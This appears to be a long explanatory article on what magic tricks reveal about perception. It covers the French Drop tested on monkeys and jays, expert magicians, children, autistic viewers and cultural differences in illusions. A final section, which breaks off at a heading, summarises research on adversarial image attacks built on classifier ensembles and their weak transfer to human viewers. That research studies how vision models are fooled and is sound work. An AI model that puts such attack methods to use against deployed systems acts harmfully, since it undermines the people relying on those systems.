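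Kuhn and colleagues still think psychologists can learn from magicians' methods, even if magicians are wrong about why they work. In one card trick, the magician places a card where people are most likely to pick it, and magicians predicted very accurately how often this works. In another, a spectator cuts the deck and the magician secretly gives them the original top card. Magicians thought a delay before the spectator took the card was the most important part, but experiments found that it had no effect. Magicians can see how often people pick a card by doing the trick many times. To find out whether the delay matters, they would have to do the trick without it and compare the results, which a magician with a working routine has little reason to try.

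## Which tricks fool monkeys and jays

You can find out what a trick depends on by changing one part of it, or by showing the same trick to different spectators. Human audiences are of limited use for the second method because nearly everyone has two hands and has watched people pass things around since infancy. Monkeys and birds have different bodies and experience. If a trick fools people but not marmosets, it probably depends on something that people have and marmosets lack.

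### The thumb that nobody sees

In the French Drop, a magician pretends to pass an object from one hand to the other, relying on spectators being unable to see the receiving hand's thumb. The magician holds up the object in one hand and reaches over with the other, its palm facing the magician, so that its fingers hide both the object and its thumb. In a real transfer, the hidden thumb would pinch the object against the fingers, but in the trick it takes nothing, and the second hand closes and moves away while the object stays in the first.

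Even in a real hand-over, spectators don't see the thumb take hold. They know it is behind the fingers and assume it grips the object, as thumbs usually do.

### Three species with different thumbs

Garcia-Pelegrin, Miller and colleagues (2023) tested whether this assumption depends on having such a thumb. In *Manual action expectation and biomechanical ability in three species*, they compared three kinds of New World monkey. Capuchins can pinch food between the pads of the thumb and a finger (a precision grip). Squirrel monkeys have a hinge-like thumb joint that prevents this, but they can press the thumb against the side of a finger. Marmosets have thumbs that line up with their fingers, so they pick things up by closing the whole hand around them or squeezing them between two fingers. The researchers expected the French Drop to fool only the capuchins.

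Elias Garcia-Pelegrin, who is also a trained magician, performed for eight monkeys of each species through the mesh of their enclosures. The monkeys had first learned that they could open only one of two closed fists, and had then learned to follow food that visibly moved from one hand to the other. In the test, a monkey that chose the correct fist ate the food inside, which was a peanut for capuchins, a mealworm for squirrel monkeys or a marshmallow for marmosets. Each monkey saw each version of the trick twice, once starting from each hand, giving 16 choices per species for each version.

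According to the University of Cambridge, the French Drop fooled capuchins 81 percent of the time, squirrel monkeys 93 percent and marmosets 6 percent. That is 13, 15 and 1 of the 16 choices.

The experiment had two controls. One was a real hand-over with the same grip, in which the hidden thumb did take the food. The other was a new trick, the "power drop", in which the second hand pretended to grab the food with all its fingers and press it against the palm. All three species can make this movement, which doesn't involve a hidden thumb. The power drop was also paired with a real hand-over.

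The table shows which hand each species chose most often, with the number of choices where known. The first hand is the one that held the food at the start.

| What the magician did | Where the food was | Capuchins | Squirrel monkeys | Marmosets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Drop | First hand | Second (13 of 16) | Second (15 of 16) | First (15 of 16) |
| Real hand-over, same grip | Second hand | Second | Second | First |
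| Power drop | First hand | Second (13 of 16) | Second | Second (15 of 16) |
| Real hand-over, whole-hand grip | Second hand | Second | Second | Second |

The second row shows that the marmosets hadn't seen through the French Drop. When the magician actually passed the marshmallow to the other hand, using the same grip, they still tended to choose the first hand, which was now empty. This result is less certain than the others, since guessing would produce a split at least as uneven about 7 percent of the time.

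### Whether marmosets just stay with the first hand

Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues think that in the first two rows the marmosets simply chose the hand that had held the food at the start. But the same marmosets nearly always chose the second hand after the power drop, and usually did so after the real version of that move. If they had always chosen the first hand, the experiment would have revealed nothing about thumbs.

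The power drop also rules out several simpler explanations. If marmosets could smell the marshmallow, or if the magician unintentionally gave away where it was, they should have found it after the power drop too. They must also have been able to follow human hands. If anything, they had more experience of them than the other monkeys did, because people regularly handled and fed them in their laboratory colony. The zoos that kept the other two species discouraged handling and usually scattered the food.

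Only eight animals of each species were tested, but the main result for marmosets is unlikely to be luck. They made only one wrong choice in 16, so at least seven of the eight must have been right both times. An animal that guesses has a one in four chance of being right both times, so the chance that at least seven of eight would manage it is about 1 in 2,600. A preference for the left or right fist can't explain the result either, because the food started once on each side, and an animal that always chose the same side would be right exactly once.

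It is harder to show that the thumb causes the difference. The three species differ in many other ways. For example, a brain region involved in both making and watching hand movements is much larger in capuchins than in marmosets. Testing more species might separate the effect of the thumb from these other differences, but testing more marmosets would not. The two tricks also differ in more than the thumb, because closing a whole hand around food may look more like a grab, even to an animal that knows nothing about grips.

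Capuchins and squirrel monkeys mostly chose the second hand in all four rows of the table. They may have inferred a grab each time, as people do. Or they may just have learned to pick the second hand whenever one hand reaches for the other, since they had earned food in the last stage of training by choosing the hand it moved to. The experiment didn't test this with a version in which the hands met but the food visibly stayed where it was. The marmosets had the same training and still treated the two grips differently, so most of the evidence that grip matters comes from them.

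### Does predicting a movement require being able to make it?

The researchers conclude that what an observer's hands can do strongly influences which movements it expects from others. They draw on common-coding theory, the idea that the brain uses the same codes to perform an action and to recognise it in someone else. As support, they cite a study of capoeira dancers, whose brains responded more strongly to videos of capoeira than to videos of ballet. But scientists still dispute whether this kind of response helps people understand an action or merely accompanies understanding.

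Squirrel monkeys are a problem for the strict version of the theory because they can't make a precision grip, yet the French Drop fooled them at least as often as it fooled the capuchins. Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues suggest that a rough version of a movement is enough, since squirrel monkeys can hide the thumb behind their fingers and press it against the side of one. This is plausible, but they proposed it after their prediction had failed, and it needs a test on other animals. They also suggest that squirrel monkeys might understand what an opposable thumb can do without relying on their own experience of the movement.

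Evidence from people counts against the idea that the ability is necessary. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) sums up earlier studies in which people who had never had the use of hands understood other people's hand actions as accurately and quickly as anyone else, and with the same biases. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) found that people born without arms or hands recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as others did, but concluded that simulating a movement in one's own motor system helps when conditions are difficult. The French Drop may be such a case, because the fingers hide the most important part of the movement. Showing it to people born without hands would be a more direct test than comparing species.

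Having the right kind of thumb isn't enough to make the trick work either. *The Comparative Science of Magic*, Garcia-Pelegrin's thesis, reports that magicians don't show the usual biases when they watch sleight of hand. In Scientific American's *Magic Is (Literally) for the Birds*, the magician Jamy Ian Swiss said that young children also see through feigned hand-overs, because they don't yet make all the assumptions that adults make. His observation wasn't tested in an experiment, but it suggests that spectators have to learn what a reaching hand usually does. The marmosets suggest that watching hands may not be enough to learn this. Their own hands may affect what they can learn from watching, but that doesn't mean an animal can predict only the movements it can make.

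### Three tricks for six jays

Garcia-Pelegrin had already performed magic tricks for Eurasian jays, which have no hands. These members of the crow family hide food from rivals, sometimes by pretending to bury it while keeping it in a throat pouch. *Exploring the perceptual inabilities of Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) using magic effects* (2021) compared six jays with 80 people on three tricks. The first was the French Drop. In the second, palming, the magician seems to pass an object to the other hand but keeps it hidden in the palm. In the third, the fast pass, the object does cross to the other hand, but too quickly for the spectator to notice.

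The jays watched live performances and got a worm if they chose correctly, while the people watched videos. People chose the correct hand between 13 and 27 percent of the time, depending on the trick (Luntz 2021, *Can You Beat A Bird At Spotting A Magic Trick?*).

| Trick | Where the worm was | Jays that chose correctly | Jays that chose the first hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palming | First hand | 60% | 60% |
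| French Drop | First hand | 70% | 70% |
| Fast pass | Second hand | 26% | 74% |

These are shares of choices, not of birds. The last column, which follows from the other two, shows that the jays mostly stayed with the hand where the worm had started in all three tricks. That was correct for two of the tricks and wrong for the third. People, by contrast, wrongly chose the second hand after a feigned hand-over and the first hand after the fast pass.

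The study also included slow versions of the movements. According to ScienceAlert, these suggested that jays assumed the worm had stayed put unless they saw it move, rather than simply ignoring the second hand. This rule explains all three results. It protects a jay from the French Drop even if the bird doesn't detect the deception, but it fails when the worm moves too fast to see.

The birds' advantage over people is easy to exaggerate. Luntz notes that people were almost perfect in most of the comparison tests, while even the best jays made many mistakes. Getting 60 or 70 percent right is also not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The jays may have paid less attention, or found human hands harder to follow.

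Watching human hands doesn't seem to give jays the expectation that the French Drop relies on. People had raised these birds, and a 2026 review, *Development of cognition in corvids*, points out that even birds with long experience of being fed by hand lack this expectation. This matches the marmosets, but jays differ from people in so many ways that their lack of thumbs can't be singled out as the cause.

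### Tricks of speed and tricks of expectation

The French Drop and palming depend on expectation. The spectator sees a movement that usually passes an object from one hand to the other and concludes that the object has moved. The fast pass moves the object in front of the spectator too quickly to be seen, so the spectator has no reason to think it has moved. Slowing down the fast pass would expose the method, but in a slow French Drop the fingers would still hide whether the thumb had closed.

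An expectation-based trick can fool only spectators who have learned the expectation, whereas a speed-based trick could fool any animal whose eyes or attention can't keep up, even one that knows nothing about hands. This fits the results for jays. Garcia-Pelegrin's thesis also reports that the fast-motion trick affected all the species tested similarly, despite large differences in their visual systems.

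The fast pass may fool people and jays for different reasons. Scientific American's *How Magic Tricks Help Us Understand Animal Minds* explains that people's eyes jump when they shift their gaze, and that they see nothing for a split second during the jump. Birds rely less on such jumps and see fast movement better than people do, so Garcia-Pelegrin had expected the fast pass to fail on them. A video of one jay, Homer, suggests another explanation. Homer watched the worm with one eye, then turned to face the magician when the hands moved, and may have briefly seen nothing while switching to both eyes. Garcia-Pelegrin's own article, The Conversation's *We performed magic tricks on birds*, says further research is needed to establish whether birds and people have the same blind spots. The thesis leaves open whether the weakness comes from a common ancestor or evolved separately. If it evolved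 separately, the fast pass transfers between spectators who fail for different reasons.

Jays have expectations about food, even if they lack the ones about hands that the French Drop requires. Scientific American describes another experiment, in which the psychologist Alex Schnell pretended to drop a waxworm into a cup that already held a piece of cheese. A jay called Jaylo tipped over the cup, found the cheese, checked again for the worm and left without eating. Jaylo had mistaken the fake drop for a real one, so some false hand movements can fool jays.

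Gabriella Smith has since tested two other birds, keas and Goffin's cockatoos, with a box whose hidden shelf catches one treat while another waits underneath. The box tests what the birds expect to find, so it can't settle the question about thumbs. Nicola Clayton, who leads the Cambridge laboratory, hopes to try magic on cuttlefish next. The University of Cambridge's *DTP researcher exploring how magic can illuminate brain's hidden processes* describes a doctoral project in the same laboratory that aims to reproduce such illusions in artificial agents, whose sources of information researchers can change one at a time. They can't do this with monkeys, because monkeys with different thumbs also have different brains and lives.

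## How spectators differ in what fools them

People differ from one another far less than they differ from marmosets or jays. The mechanisms of perception, attention, memory and inference work in much the same way in nearly everyone, and a trick that fools a theatre of strangers presumably depends on this *shared cognitive architecture*. But a trick can fail on a spectator who has trained as a magician or seen it before. Age, autism and culture may also matter, though the evidence on these is thinner.

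### Experienced magicians

*Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects* (Garcia-Pelegrin, Wilkins and Clayton, 2022) tested whether people who perform sleight of hand recognise it. In the study, 165 non-magicians and 93 magicians watched videos of a magician's hands and chose the hand that held a coin at the end. The videos showed two tricks, palming and the French Drop, which both leave the coin in the first hand, and a genuine version of each, in which the coin moves to the second. In the genuine version of palming, viewers could see the coin fall from one hand into the other. In the genuine version of the French Drop, the fingers hid the coin just as they do in the trick, and it never came back into view.

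In the table, "right" means that a group chose the correct hand significantly more often than guessing would, and "wrong" means significantly less often.

| Viewers | Palming | Genuine version of palming | French Drop | Genuine version of the French Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-magicians | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Magicians, 1–4 years' practice | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Magicians, 5–10 years' practice | Right | Right | Right | No better than guessing |
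| Magicians, over 10 years' practice | Right | Right | Right | No better than guessing |

Knowing the secret of a sleight doesn't seem to be enough to see through it. Magicians usually learn both of these sleights early, so most of the beginners probably knew the secrets, yet the sleights fooled them about as often as they fooled everyone else.

The last column shows that the experienced magicians did no better than guessing on a real hand-over, which non-magicians usually got right. Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues suggest that years of deceiving people had made the magicians suspect a trick whenever a movement was ambiguous.

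When viewers can't tell the French Drop from a real hand-over, the more suspicious ones catch more tricks but misjudge more real hand-overs. Suppose such a viewer chooses the first hand on a share p of viewings. That viewer will be right on a share p of the French Drops and 1 − p of the real hand-overs. A trusting viewer with p = 0.2 gets 20 percent of the tricks and 80 percent of the real hand-overs right. A suspicious viewer with p = 0.5 gets half of each right. In a test with equal numbers of both, the two viewers have the same overall score. Nearly all hand-overs outside magic shows are real, so the trusting viewer would be right far more often there.

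The experienced magicians probably relied on more than suspicion. They did better than guessing on the French Drop and about as well as guessing on the real version, so their two scores add up to more than 100 percent, which suspicion alone can't produce. They may have noticed some small difference between the movements.

Magicians may also be suspicious only of movements that look like magic. In an earlier experiment by Quarona and colleagues, magicians with more than ten years' experience were better than other people at telling a mimed grasp from a real one, and no worse at recognising real grasps when something hid the object. Those movements were ordinary reaching, and nobody had reason to expect a sleight.

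The five-year threshold is only a rough guide, because the study sorted magicians into three broad groups, did not record how much they practised, and used only one magician to perform the sleights.

### Seeing a trick again

Seeing some tricks once is enough for a spectator to spot the method the next time. In *Magic and fixation*, Kuhn and Tatler (2005) tested a live trick in which a magician makes a lighter and then a cigarette disappear by dropping them. Ten of the 20 viewers thought they had come to rate pictures, and none of them noticed the cigarette fall. The other ten knew that both objects would disappear and were trying to work out how, but only two noticed it fall. The magician then repeated the trick for the remaining 18 viewers, and all of them described the method correctly.

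Viewers' eyes moved in much the same way during both performances. Of the 16 viewers with usable recordings of the second performance, only four looked directly at the falling cigarette. The others mostly looked at the magician's other hand or shoulder, as they had the first time. On average, viewers' gaze was 19 degrees away from the cigarette when they missed it and 16 degrees away during the second performance, when everyone saw it. They probably changed where they directed their attention rather than where they looked. The trick depends on a state of attention that nearly all first-time viewers share and lose once they have seen the ending.

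Some tricks still fool most people after several viewings. In *Never Repeat the Same Trick Twice*, Ekroll, De Bruyckere and colleagues (2018) showed 40 people videos of eight tricks, three times each, and asked for an explanation after every viewing. Four of the tricks relied mainly on attention, and the other four relied on amodal completion, as the linking rings do. After three viewings, at most 19 percent of people had solved each completion trick, while at least 42 percent had solved each attention trick.

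The attention tricks were easier from the start, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers compared two tricks of each kind that were about equally hard, with 5 to 10 percent of people solving them on first viewing. Further viewings still helped much more with the attention tricks. Spectators can attend to something new on a second viewing, but the completed shape looks the same every time, so they have to doubt what they see to solve that kind of trick.

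The viewers were acquaintances of the researchers, and the magician knew what the experiment was meant to show. His knowledge could have affected how well he performed each kind of trick, but it can't easily explain why the gap widened, because viewers saw the same recording each time.

Attention tricks also vary a good deal. *Magic and Misdirection* (Hergovich and Oberfichtner, 2016) mentions a version of the cups and balls that still fooled 55 percent of people after six showings. Ekroll and colleagues point to a pretended coin toss that also still fools people when repeated, and suggest it may work through a visual illusion instead of misdirected attention.

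### Children and adults

A trick can fool people of all ages and still leave them with different beliefs about what happened. *Explanations of a magic trick across the life span* (Olson, Demacheva and Raz, 2015) compares how 167 children aged 4 to 13 and 1,008 people aged 14 to 90 explained a trick in which a magician seems to break a pen and then opens his empty hands. The pen had shot inside his jacket. The children watched a silent 15-second video of the trick. The older group, most of them young adults, had seen the trick for an earlier study.

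Hardly anyone found the method. None of the children did at first, and 2 percent did after questions that prompted them to think of alternatives. In the older group, 5 percent were right at first and 9 percent after prompting.

The wrong answers changed with age. Children aged 4 to 6 usually said the pen "just disappears" or that the magician had broken it, and younger children were more likely to think the trick needed superpowers or a magic potion. Children aged 7 to 9 gave explanations that were possible but unlikely. Some said the pen was up the magician's sleeves, although he had rolled them up, and one thought the magician's body was a hollow mannequin. From about 10, children began to suggest trick pens, hidden pockets and camera effects.

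A four-year-old who thinks the pen really broke or dissolved has missed the method but may not have experienced the effect either, since nothing impossible has happened as far as the child knows. It is hard to be sure, because a child who says the pen dissolved may mean only that it looked that way in the video. Some children may also have taken "superpowers" to mean unusual skill.

Of the children with wrong explanations, 84 percent still rated their confidence at or above the middle of a five-point scale. Confidence fell with age during childhood and seemed to rise again among adults. The rise is uncertain because only 29 people in the older group were 40 or over, and because the older participants included a larger share of men, who were more confident than women.

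The pen trick was too hard to show whether children are easier to fool than adults. In *Don't get misdirected!*, Kuhn and Teszka used the video of the falling lighter, which about half of their viewers noticed. Nineteen of 28 children aged 7 to 10 (68 percent) missed the fall, compared with 13 of 31 adults (42 percent). None of the children were looking at the hand that dropped the lighter, but seven adults were, and all seven saw it fall.

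Kuhn and Teszka conclude that children have less control over their attention than adults, which fits other research on that age group. The children also looked at the magician's face sooner, after 260 milliseconds instead of 319. But adults know more about magic tricks and may have known to watch the other hand. The difference in how many missed the fall also depended on the seven adults who looked at the right hand. Without them, 54 percent of adults missed it, which was not significantly different from the children's rate.

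Magicians report the opposite for some other tricks. Jamy Ian Swiss observed that young children see through feigned hand-overs, which rely on a learned expectation. Children may have weaker expectations about hands and also weaker control over their attention, which would make them harder to fool with a French Drop and easier to fool with a falling lighter. Showing both tricks to the same children could test this.

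### Autistic spectators

Autistic people tend to be less sensitive to social cues and better at noticing non-social details. In the vanishing ball illusion, a magician pretends to throw a ball and looks up as if following it. Kuhn, Kourkoulou and Leekam (2010), in *How Magic Changes Our Expectations About Autism*, therefore predicted that the illusion would fool autistic people less often, but it fooled them more often.

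The experiment compared 15 autistic teenagers and young adults with 16 non-autistic people of similar age, according to Association for Psychological Science's *Magic Tricks Reveal Surprising Results About Autism*. After watching a video of the trick, participants marked on a still picture where they last saw the ball. Both groups looked at the magician's face and eyes, but the autistic viewers took longer to do so. They also had trouble keeping their eyes on the ball when it really was in the air. The researchers suggest that autistic people have difficulty moving their attention to the right place quickly enough. A viewer whose eyes lag behind the ball on the real throws is less likely to notice that it never leaves the hand on the final, fake throw.

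Kuhn also suggested that the autistic participants, who were students at a special college, may have learned to use social cues there. This is plausible, since *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, a 2016 review, notes that many autistic people do follow another person's gaze, especially when told to.

The prediction may have rested on a wrong assumption about the trick. Thomas and Didierjean later used a masked magician to show that the illusion works without the magician's gaze, so ignoring the gaze would not protect anyone. Social cues do matter in some other tricks. In Hergovich and Oberfichtner's experiment with 120 people, social cues alone made viewers more likely to miss the method of a cups-and-balls routine. Such a trick would be a better test of the original idea.

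The study had 31 participants and used one short video, so the result needs repeating. The blog post *Can a magician trick people with autism?* (2010) pointed out that the researchers had no comparison video without social cues, and that the autistic viewers may not have followed the ball closely enough.

No one seems to have tried to replicate the earlier study directly. The closest study is *Gaze and visual search strategies of children with Asperger syndrome/high functioning autism* (2014), in which 21 autistic children and 31 others watched a different trick. The autistic children looked at the magician's eyes less often and for less time than the others, unlike the autistic viewers in the earlier study. But the results don't show which children the trick fooled.

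### Where the evidence comes from

The idea that tricks transfer between cultures is mostly an assumption. Of the 55 studies that De Lucas and Duñabeitia reviewed, 22 came from the United Kingdom, eight from the United States, and 19 from the rest of Europe, Canada and Australia. Four came from Japan, one each from Taiwan and Colombia, and none from Africa. Most of the participants were adults at universities.

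Olson and colleagues write that magic tricks work across cultures, but the source they cite for this is *Magic, Faith, and Healing*, a 1964 book of studies in psychiatry, according to its subtitle.

Visual illusions are a better-studied case. Like completion tricks, they persist even when the viewer knows the truth. In the *Müller-Lyer illusion*, a line with fins that open outwards at its ends looks longer than an equal line with fins that fold back over it, like arrowheads, even to someone who has measured both.

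### The Müller-Lyer illusion across societies

For decades, the Müller-Lyer illusion was the most famous evidence that culture affects how people see. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) traces the claim to the 1960s, when Segall and colleagues showed the figure to members of more than a dozen societies. American students saw a strong illusion, while the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, hardly seemed to see it. The usual explanation was that people who grow up among walls and right-angled corners learn to interpret the fins at the ends of the lines as corners in depth. People who grow up without carpentry would not learn this, so the lines would look equal to them.

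Amir and Firestone argue that this explanation is almost certainly false, for five reasons:

- Other animals from a wide range of habitats experience the illusion.
- The patterns found in natural scenes are enough to account for it.
- It works without straight lines. As Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* explains, the lines can be curved, or dots can replace them.
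- It also occurs in senses other than sight.
- People who were born blind and later gained their sight experience it too.

They also found that the old data were inconsistent. In 1901, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that Murray Islanders in the Torres Strait saw the illusion, though less strongly than English adults. A few years later he tested three groups in India. The Todas saw a weaker illusion than the English did, but the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the jungle, saw the strongest illusion of any group. The carpentry explanation predicts the reverse. Rivers worried that translation problems had caused some of the differences.

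The five reasons are strongest against the idea that the illusion exists only because of culture, but experience could still make it somewhat stronger or weaker. There is some evidence against one likely influence, learning to read. PsyPost's *carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* describes a large experiment in which Huettig and colleagues found no sign that literacy changed how people saw illusions.

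### Rectangles or circles

Other research from 2025 points the other way. The *Coffer illusion* is a picture in which people can see either rectangles or circles. In *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, researchers showed it to people in the United States and Britain and to Himba people in traditional villages in Namibia. They found that 97 percent of the American and British participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96 percent of the Himba villagers saw only circles or saw them first.

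A third group, who were used to rectangular structures, gave more mixed answers. According to blue News, 19 percent of them saw only circles, 67 percent saw circles and then rectangles, and 13 percent saw rectangles and then circles. This fits the idea that exposure to rectangular buildings affects what people notice. But groups with different buildings also differ in many other ways, such as schooling and experience with pictures, so the comparison can't show that buildings are the cause.

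The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The Müller-Lyer illusion makes people misjudge a length, whereas the Coffer picture contains both shapes, and the experiment measured which one people saw first. Four in five people in the third group eventually saw both. People could differ greatly in what they notice first even if everyone's visual system can find either shape. Amir and Firestone also accept that culture may affect some aspects of vision more than others.

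The disagreement over other figures is more direct. Amir and Firestone extend their argument to several more illusions, including the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. Earlier experiments had found this illusion weaker among Himba villagers than among British people. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* reports differences for several illusions that scientists had assumed work the same way in everyone, including figures in which people complete a partly hidden shape.

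That last result matters for magic because completion tricks otherwise seem the most likely to fool everybody. They work even on spectators who have seen them repeatedly or know the secret. But adults may have learned a perception they can't switch off. People who can read, for example, can't look at a word in their own language without reading it, and they had to learn that. If people in some societies complete hidden shapes differently, the linking rings might fool them less often. A magician could test this by performing the trick in a Himba village.

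## What happens when people see images built to fool models

Researchers can test whether an attack built on image classifiers also works on people by showing them the altered picture and asking what it is. Attacks built on ordinary classifiers shift people's answers by only a few percentage points. Attacks built on adversarially trained classifiers can change most of their answers, but only with visible changes to the picture. The studies measure errors or choices over all the attacked pictures, so their results are not transfer rates.

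### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

Nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues relied on transfer in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They built targeted attacks against ten convolutional networks at once and, for their main test, kept only the pictures that fooled all ten. They also put a layer in front of the networks that blurs a picture towards its edges, as the eye does. This kept the attack from depending on details a viewer can't see.

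In the experiment, 38 people decided whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session. The picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashing patterns. At this speed people make mistakes even with ordinary photographs, so a small effect on accuracy can be measured. The short exposure also limits feedback between brain areas. The networks used to create the perturbations have no such feedback. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, which was enough to notice, but people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original animal or vegetable.

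The perturbations might cause more errors simply by spoiling the pictures. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped perturbation was just as large and had the same texture, but no longer lined up with the picture. On two networks outside the source group, the original attacks succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time, and the flipped versions at most 1.5 percent.

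Most people were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the flipped ones: 22 of 35 with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in what appears to be the same experiment, the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped control (95 percent confidence interval).

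The control doesn't completely rule out damage to the image. A perturbation that lines up with a photograph may cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version used as the control may miss them. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave another 50 people unlimited time to classify the cat and dog images, the error rate was still 13.5 percent with the attack and 8.9 percent with the control, so hidden details may explain part of the original result.

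Another test in the 2018 study is better evidence, because both available answers were wrong. A person might see an aeroplane, altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the alteration had only made the aeroplane harder to recognise, people would have had no reason to prefer either answer. In all three groups, people chose the attack's target label significantly more than half the time. The effect was clearest in their quickest answers and was not significant in their slowest.

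Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the attack needed both the blurring layer and the large group of source networks. They illustrated this with an image of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog, but did not test it on viewers.

### A small bias with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to between 2 and 16 steps. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The original content was the same in both versions, so it could not explain their choice. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments.

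| The two versions | Choices of the predicted version, above 50% | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like or less cat-like to the networks | 3–5 points | One version may simply be sharper |
| Another object altered towards "cat", or with the same perturbation mirrored | 5–7 points | People may choose the version that looks more distorted |
| Another object altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 5–7 points | The question makes little sense, so people may interpret it differently |

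The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, and the classes are examples. The last experiment is the most convincing because people's answers about the same pair of pictures changed depending on which of the two classes the researchers asked about. A general preference for the sharper or stranger picture would not cause that change.

The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was already reliable at 2 steps. In the last experiment, 52 percent of people's choices matched the attack's prediction, compared with 85.3 percent for a network that wasn't used to build the attack.

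A simple model shows how small the human effect is. Suppose a viewer compares how cat-like the two versions seem. The perturbation contributes a difference D, and random variation from one choice to the next has a standard deviation of σ. If that variation follows a bell curve, the chance of choosing the predicted version is

Φ(D/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A choice rate of 52 percent corresponds to D/σ = 0.05, so the perturbation contributes only a twentieth as much as the typical random variation. An experiment can still detect it by collecting many choices. With n independent choices, the standard error is about 50/√n percentage points, so it takes about 2,500 choices for a bias of 2 points to reach twice the standard error.

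The perturbation makes one answer slightly more likely when a person has to choose, without changing what the person recognises. Someone looking at an altered vase still sees a vase. An average of 52 percent would also result if people clearly saw a cat 4 percent of the time and guessed otherwise, but the evidence points away from this. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that a few unusual pictures were responsible, and people who had to classify a single altered picture made relatively few mistakes even at 16 steps. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), written by two members of the team, reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

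The attacks influenced people whether or not the source networks resembled the brain's visual system. Convolutional networks take some of their design from it, while networks based on self-attention, such as vision transformers, do not. Attacks built on the two designs produced choice rates of 51.5 and 52.5 percent, not a significant difference. When people compared the two directly, they more often chose the self-attention version as more cat-like. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

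Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same complex statistical patterns in natural images. If so, some of the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues thought people did not use may weakly influence them. The 2018 study's seven authors all worked on the 2023 one too, so a replication by another team would strengthen the result.

### Guessing what the machine saw

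A *fooling image* is a pattern that looks meaningless to people but that a classifier confidently labels as a familiar object. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people could guess the label. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to "think like a machine". In the first experiment, people saw 48 images made to fool AlexNet and, for each one, chose between AlexNet's label and a label from one of the other images. They chose AlexNet's label 74 percent of the time, and 98 percent of participants did better than chance.

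Other experiments used different answer choices and kinds of attack, including ordinary photographs with a small altered patch in one corner. Most had about 200 participants. Zhou and Firestone gave the average agreement between people and the machine only for the first experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers later calculated this average in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020).

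| What people had to do | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Choose between the machine's first and second choices | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Choose from 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight images resembling television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Say which other digit the machine saw in an altered digit | 89% | 16% | 11% |
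| Choose a label for a photograph with an altered patch | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Choose a label for an altered 3D object | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The first column makes agreement look much stronger than it was. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images will match the machine about once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice as beating chance, along with half of those who matched it once. By this count, 45 percent of people guessing at random would have counted as agreeing with the machine. Across two versions of the experiment, 335 people chose from 48 labels, and none of them agreed with the machine on half or more of the images.

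The wording of the task made little difference. When Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" instead of asking people to predict the machine's answer, average agreement was again about 10 percent.

The choice of labels mattered much more. One of the fooling images contains a bright orange curve, which AlexNet called a volcano. If the other options are random objects, someone can pick "volcano" just because volcanoes are orange. Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, since these can also have an orange or curved part. They did the same for nine other images. Agreement with AlexNet fell from 49.8 percent with random alternatives to 28.5 percent with these, and guessing would give 25 percent.

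The researchers chose the competing labels by eye to make the task difficult, so 28.5 percent is probably a low estimate, while the result with random labels is a high one. But the network had picked "volcano" from 1,000 labels with more than 99 percent confidence. People seem to have used the colour and curve to rule out unlikely answers rather than recognised a volcano.

Some fooling images do resemble their labels. For example, a pattern that the network labelled a chain-link fence looks like one. But for 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the network no more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like images that AlexNet and another network, ResNet-18, labelled with high confidence. People did not match any of these images to its label significantly more often than chance.

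Dujmović and colleagues tested people on 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were competing ones. People mostly did not share what these ten networks had in common, although we might expect images that fool many networks to work better on people because they can't depend on one network's quirks.

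*SCOOTER* (2025) found a similar result with altered photographs. For most of the attacks it tested, changes that fooled more of the four other classifiers were not consistently easier or harder for people to notice. An attack can therefore transfer better between models without becoming more visible to people.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. A classifier has to give its best label in either case, and so did the people in these experiments. The researchers also doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda. Their results show that people can make sense of some machine errors, which is weaker than showing that people make the same errors.

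### Attacks built on adversarially trained networks

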